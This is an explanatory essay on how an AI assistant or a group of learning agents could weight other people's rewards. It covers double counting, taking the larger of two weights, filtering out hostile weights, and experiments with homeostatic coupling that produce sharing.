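Suppose a software assistant is planning Ann's evening. A concert would be worth 4 to her and nothing to Bob. Dinner with Bob would be worth 2 to her and 3 to him. Ann gives Bob's reward a weight of 0.5, so she would choose the concert, which scores 4, over dinner, which scores 3.5.

If the assistant counts Bob only through Ann, it also books the concert. If its designer separately gives Bob's reward a weight of 0.5, so that the assistant considers everyone its actions affect, Bob's total weight is 1 and the assistant books the dinner, which scores 5 to the concert's 4. Neither Ann nor the designer chose a weight of 1. It results only from counting Bob twice.

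The table shows how much Bob's reward would count relative to Ann's under different rules, if the assistant's direct weight on Bob is 0.5.

| Ann's weight on Bob | Through Ann only | Directly only | Both added | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the assistant counts Bob's reward only through Ann's, Bob is unprotected when they quarrel. If Ann's weight on him fell to −0.5, the assistant would give up some of her own enjoyment to spoil his evening. Counting Bob's reward directly instead protects him, but it overrules Ann when she cares about him more than the designer expected. If Bob were ill and Ann gave him a weight of 2, the assistant might buy her a concert ticket when she would rather pay for his medicine.

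Taking the larger of the two weights avoids both problems. Ann can raise Bob's weight above the designer's minimum but can't lower it past that. The minimum should probably be well under 0.5, or the assistant will often spend Ann's time and money on people she doesn't care about.

The right rule also depends on the assistant's job. An assistant that acts in Ann's place should mostly follow her shaped reward, since she would act on it herself. An assistant that divides something between Ann and Bob, such as time in a shared car, should use their raw rewards. If it used their shaped rewards, Bob would get more time because Ann is generous and he isn't.

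### Compromises

One compromise is to count an agent's raw reward plus one round of its care. If agent 2 cares about agent 3 with weight b, agent 1 trains on

u_1 = r_1 + a·(r_2 + b·r_3).

This is Samuelson's third level. It always has a finite answer, and it lets agent 2 make the sacrifice that the raw mixer blocked. If agent 2 also cares about agent 1, the designer can leave out that concern so that agent 1 doesn't count its own reward twice.

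But one round is enough to cause most of the problems on the other side. The popular agent got its double weight from a single round of its friends' care, and hostility can also spread in one round. This compromise removes the mathematical difficulties of nesting but leaves the question of fairness mostly unchanged.

A filter deals with hostility more directly by replacing negative weights with zero before an agent counts another agent's care for others. If agent 2 gives agent 3 a weight of −0.5, an agent that cares about agent 2 then ignores agent 3 instead of working against it. The caring agent still helps agent 2 escape agent 3's beam, because being hit lowers agent 2's raw reward.

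Filtering requires a judgement about which negative weights are objectionable. The envy term in inequity aversion also lowers the shaped reward of an agent that is behind when another agent gains, but its purpose may be to resist unfair treatment. Filtering is also difficult in practice because a shaped reward is a single number, so agents have to send their raw rewards and weights separately before anyone can filter them. A designer with this information can instead set the weights on raw rewards directly.

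For a group of learning agents, it is usually better to count unshaped rewards, because the weights then stay as the designer set them even if the group or its members' attitudes change. Counting shaped rewards makes more sense for an agent that represents one person, because that person's wishes for others may change and are theirs to decide.

### AI proposals built around care

Some researchers propose making care the central aim of an AI system but don't always specify what the system should count. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, define stress as the gap between a being's current and optimal states, and care as concern for relieving stress. They suggest that an agent becomes both more caring and more intelligent as it takes in the stress of others. Their model is the bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who vows to help all sentient beings.

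Doctor and colleagues don't specify whether the stress to relieve includes stress that one being feels on behalf of another. Their definition suggests that it does, since a being that wants others to do well is further from its optimal state when they suffer. An example from biology also suggests this. Neighbouring cells can pass injury signals through tiny channels, and these signals don't indicate which cell they came from. A cell therefore can't distinguish its own stress from a neighbour's, or a neighbour's own stress from stress the neighbour picked up elsewhere. Agents that receive one another's shaped rewards are in a similar position.

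Sullberg's *Engineering Compassion* builds on this work and calls for a system that acts on others' stress without making its own stability depend on relieving it. Raw mixing comes closer to this than nesting, because the agent's concern for others doesn't feed back into its own reward through theirs. Sullberg also wants the system to recognise what beings need rather than what it assumes they need, but doesn't give a formula.

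Experiments have to be more specific. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, each agent tries to keep its energy near a healthy level, and its drive measures how far it is from that level. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. When the researchers only let this agent see its partner's energy, it rarely shared. It did share when they set its drive to

D = D_own + 0.5·D_partner.

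The partner's drive here depends only on the partner's own energy, so this is raw mixing. With this formula, agents that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could see it learned to share when it was low. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) draws on this kind of result to argue that care arises when an agent's drive includes its partner's departure from a healthy state.

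*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an agent that plans only for its own internal state. Seeing the partner's state made no difference unless the partner's distress also fed into the agent's own. In a one-step test, the agent switched from eating to sharing when this link's strength reached about 0.91. In a longer task, the link led the agent to fetch food for its partner, but didn't guarantee a rescue when staying alive used more energy.

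These experiments show that an agent needs both information and a motive to help, but they don't show that the motive should include the partner's care for others. Including it would also bring back the limits on nested weights. With three hungry agents, a weight of 0.5 would already be too high.
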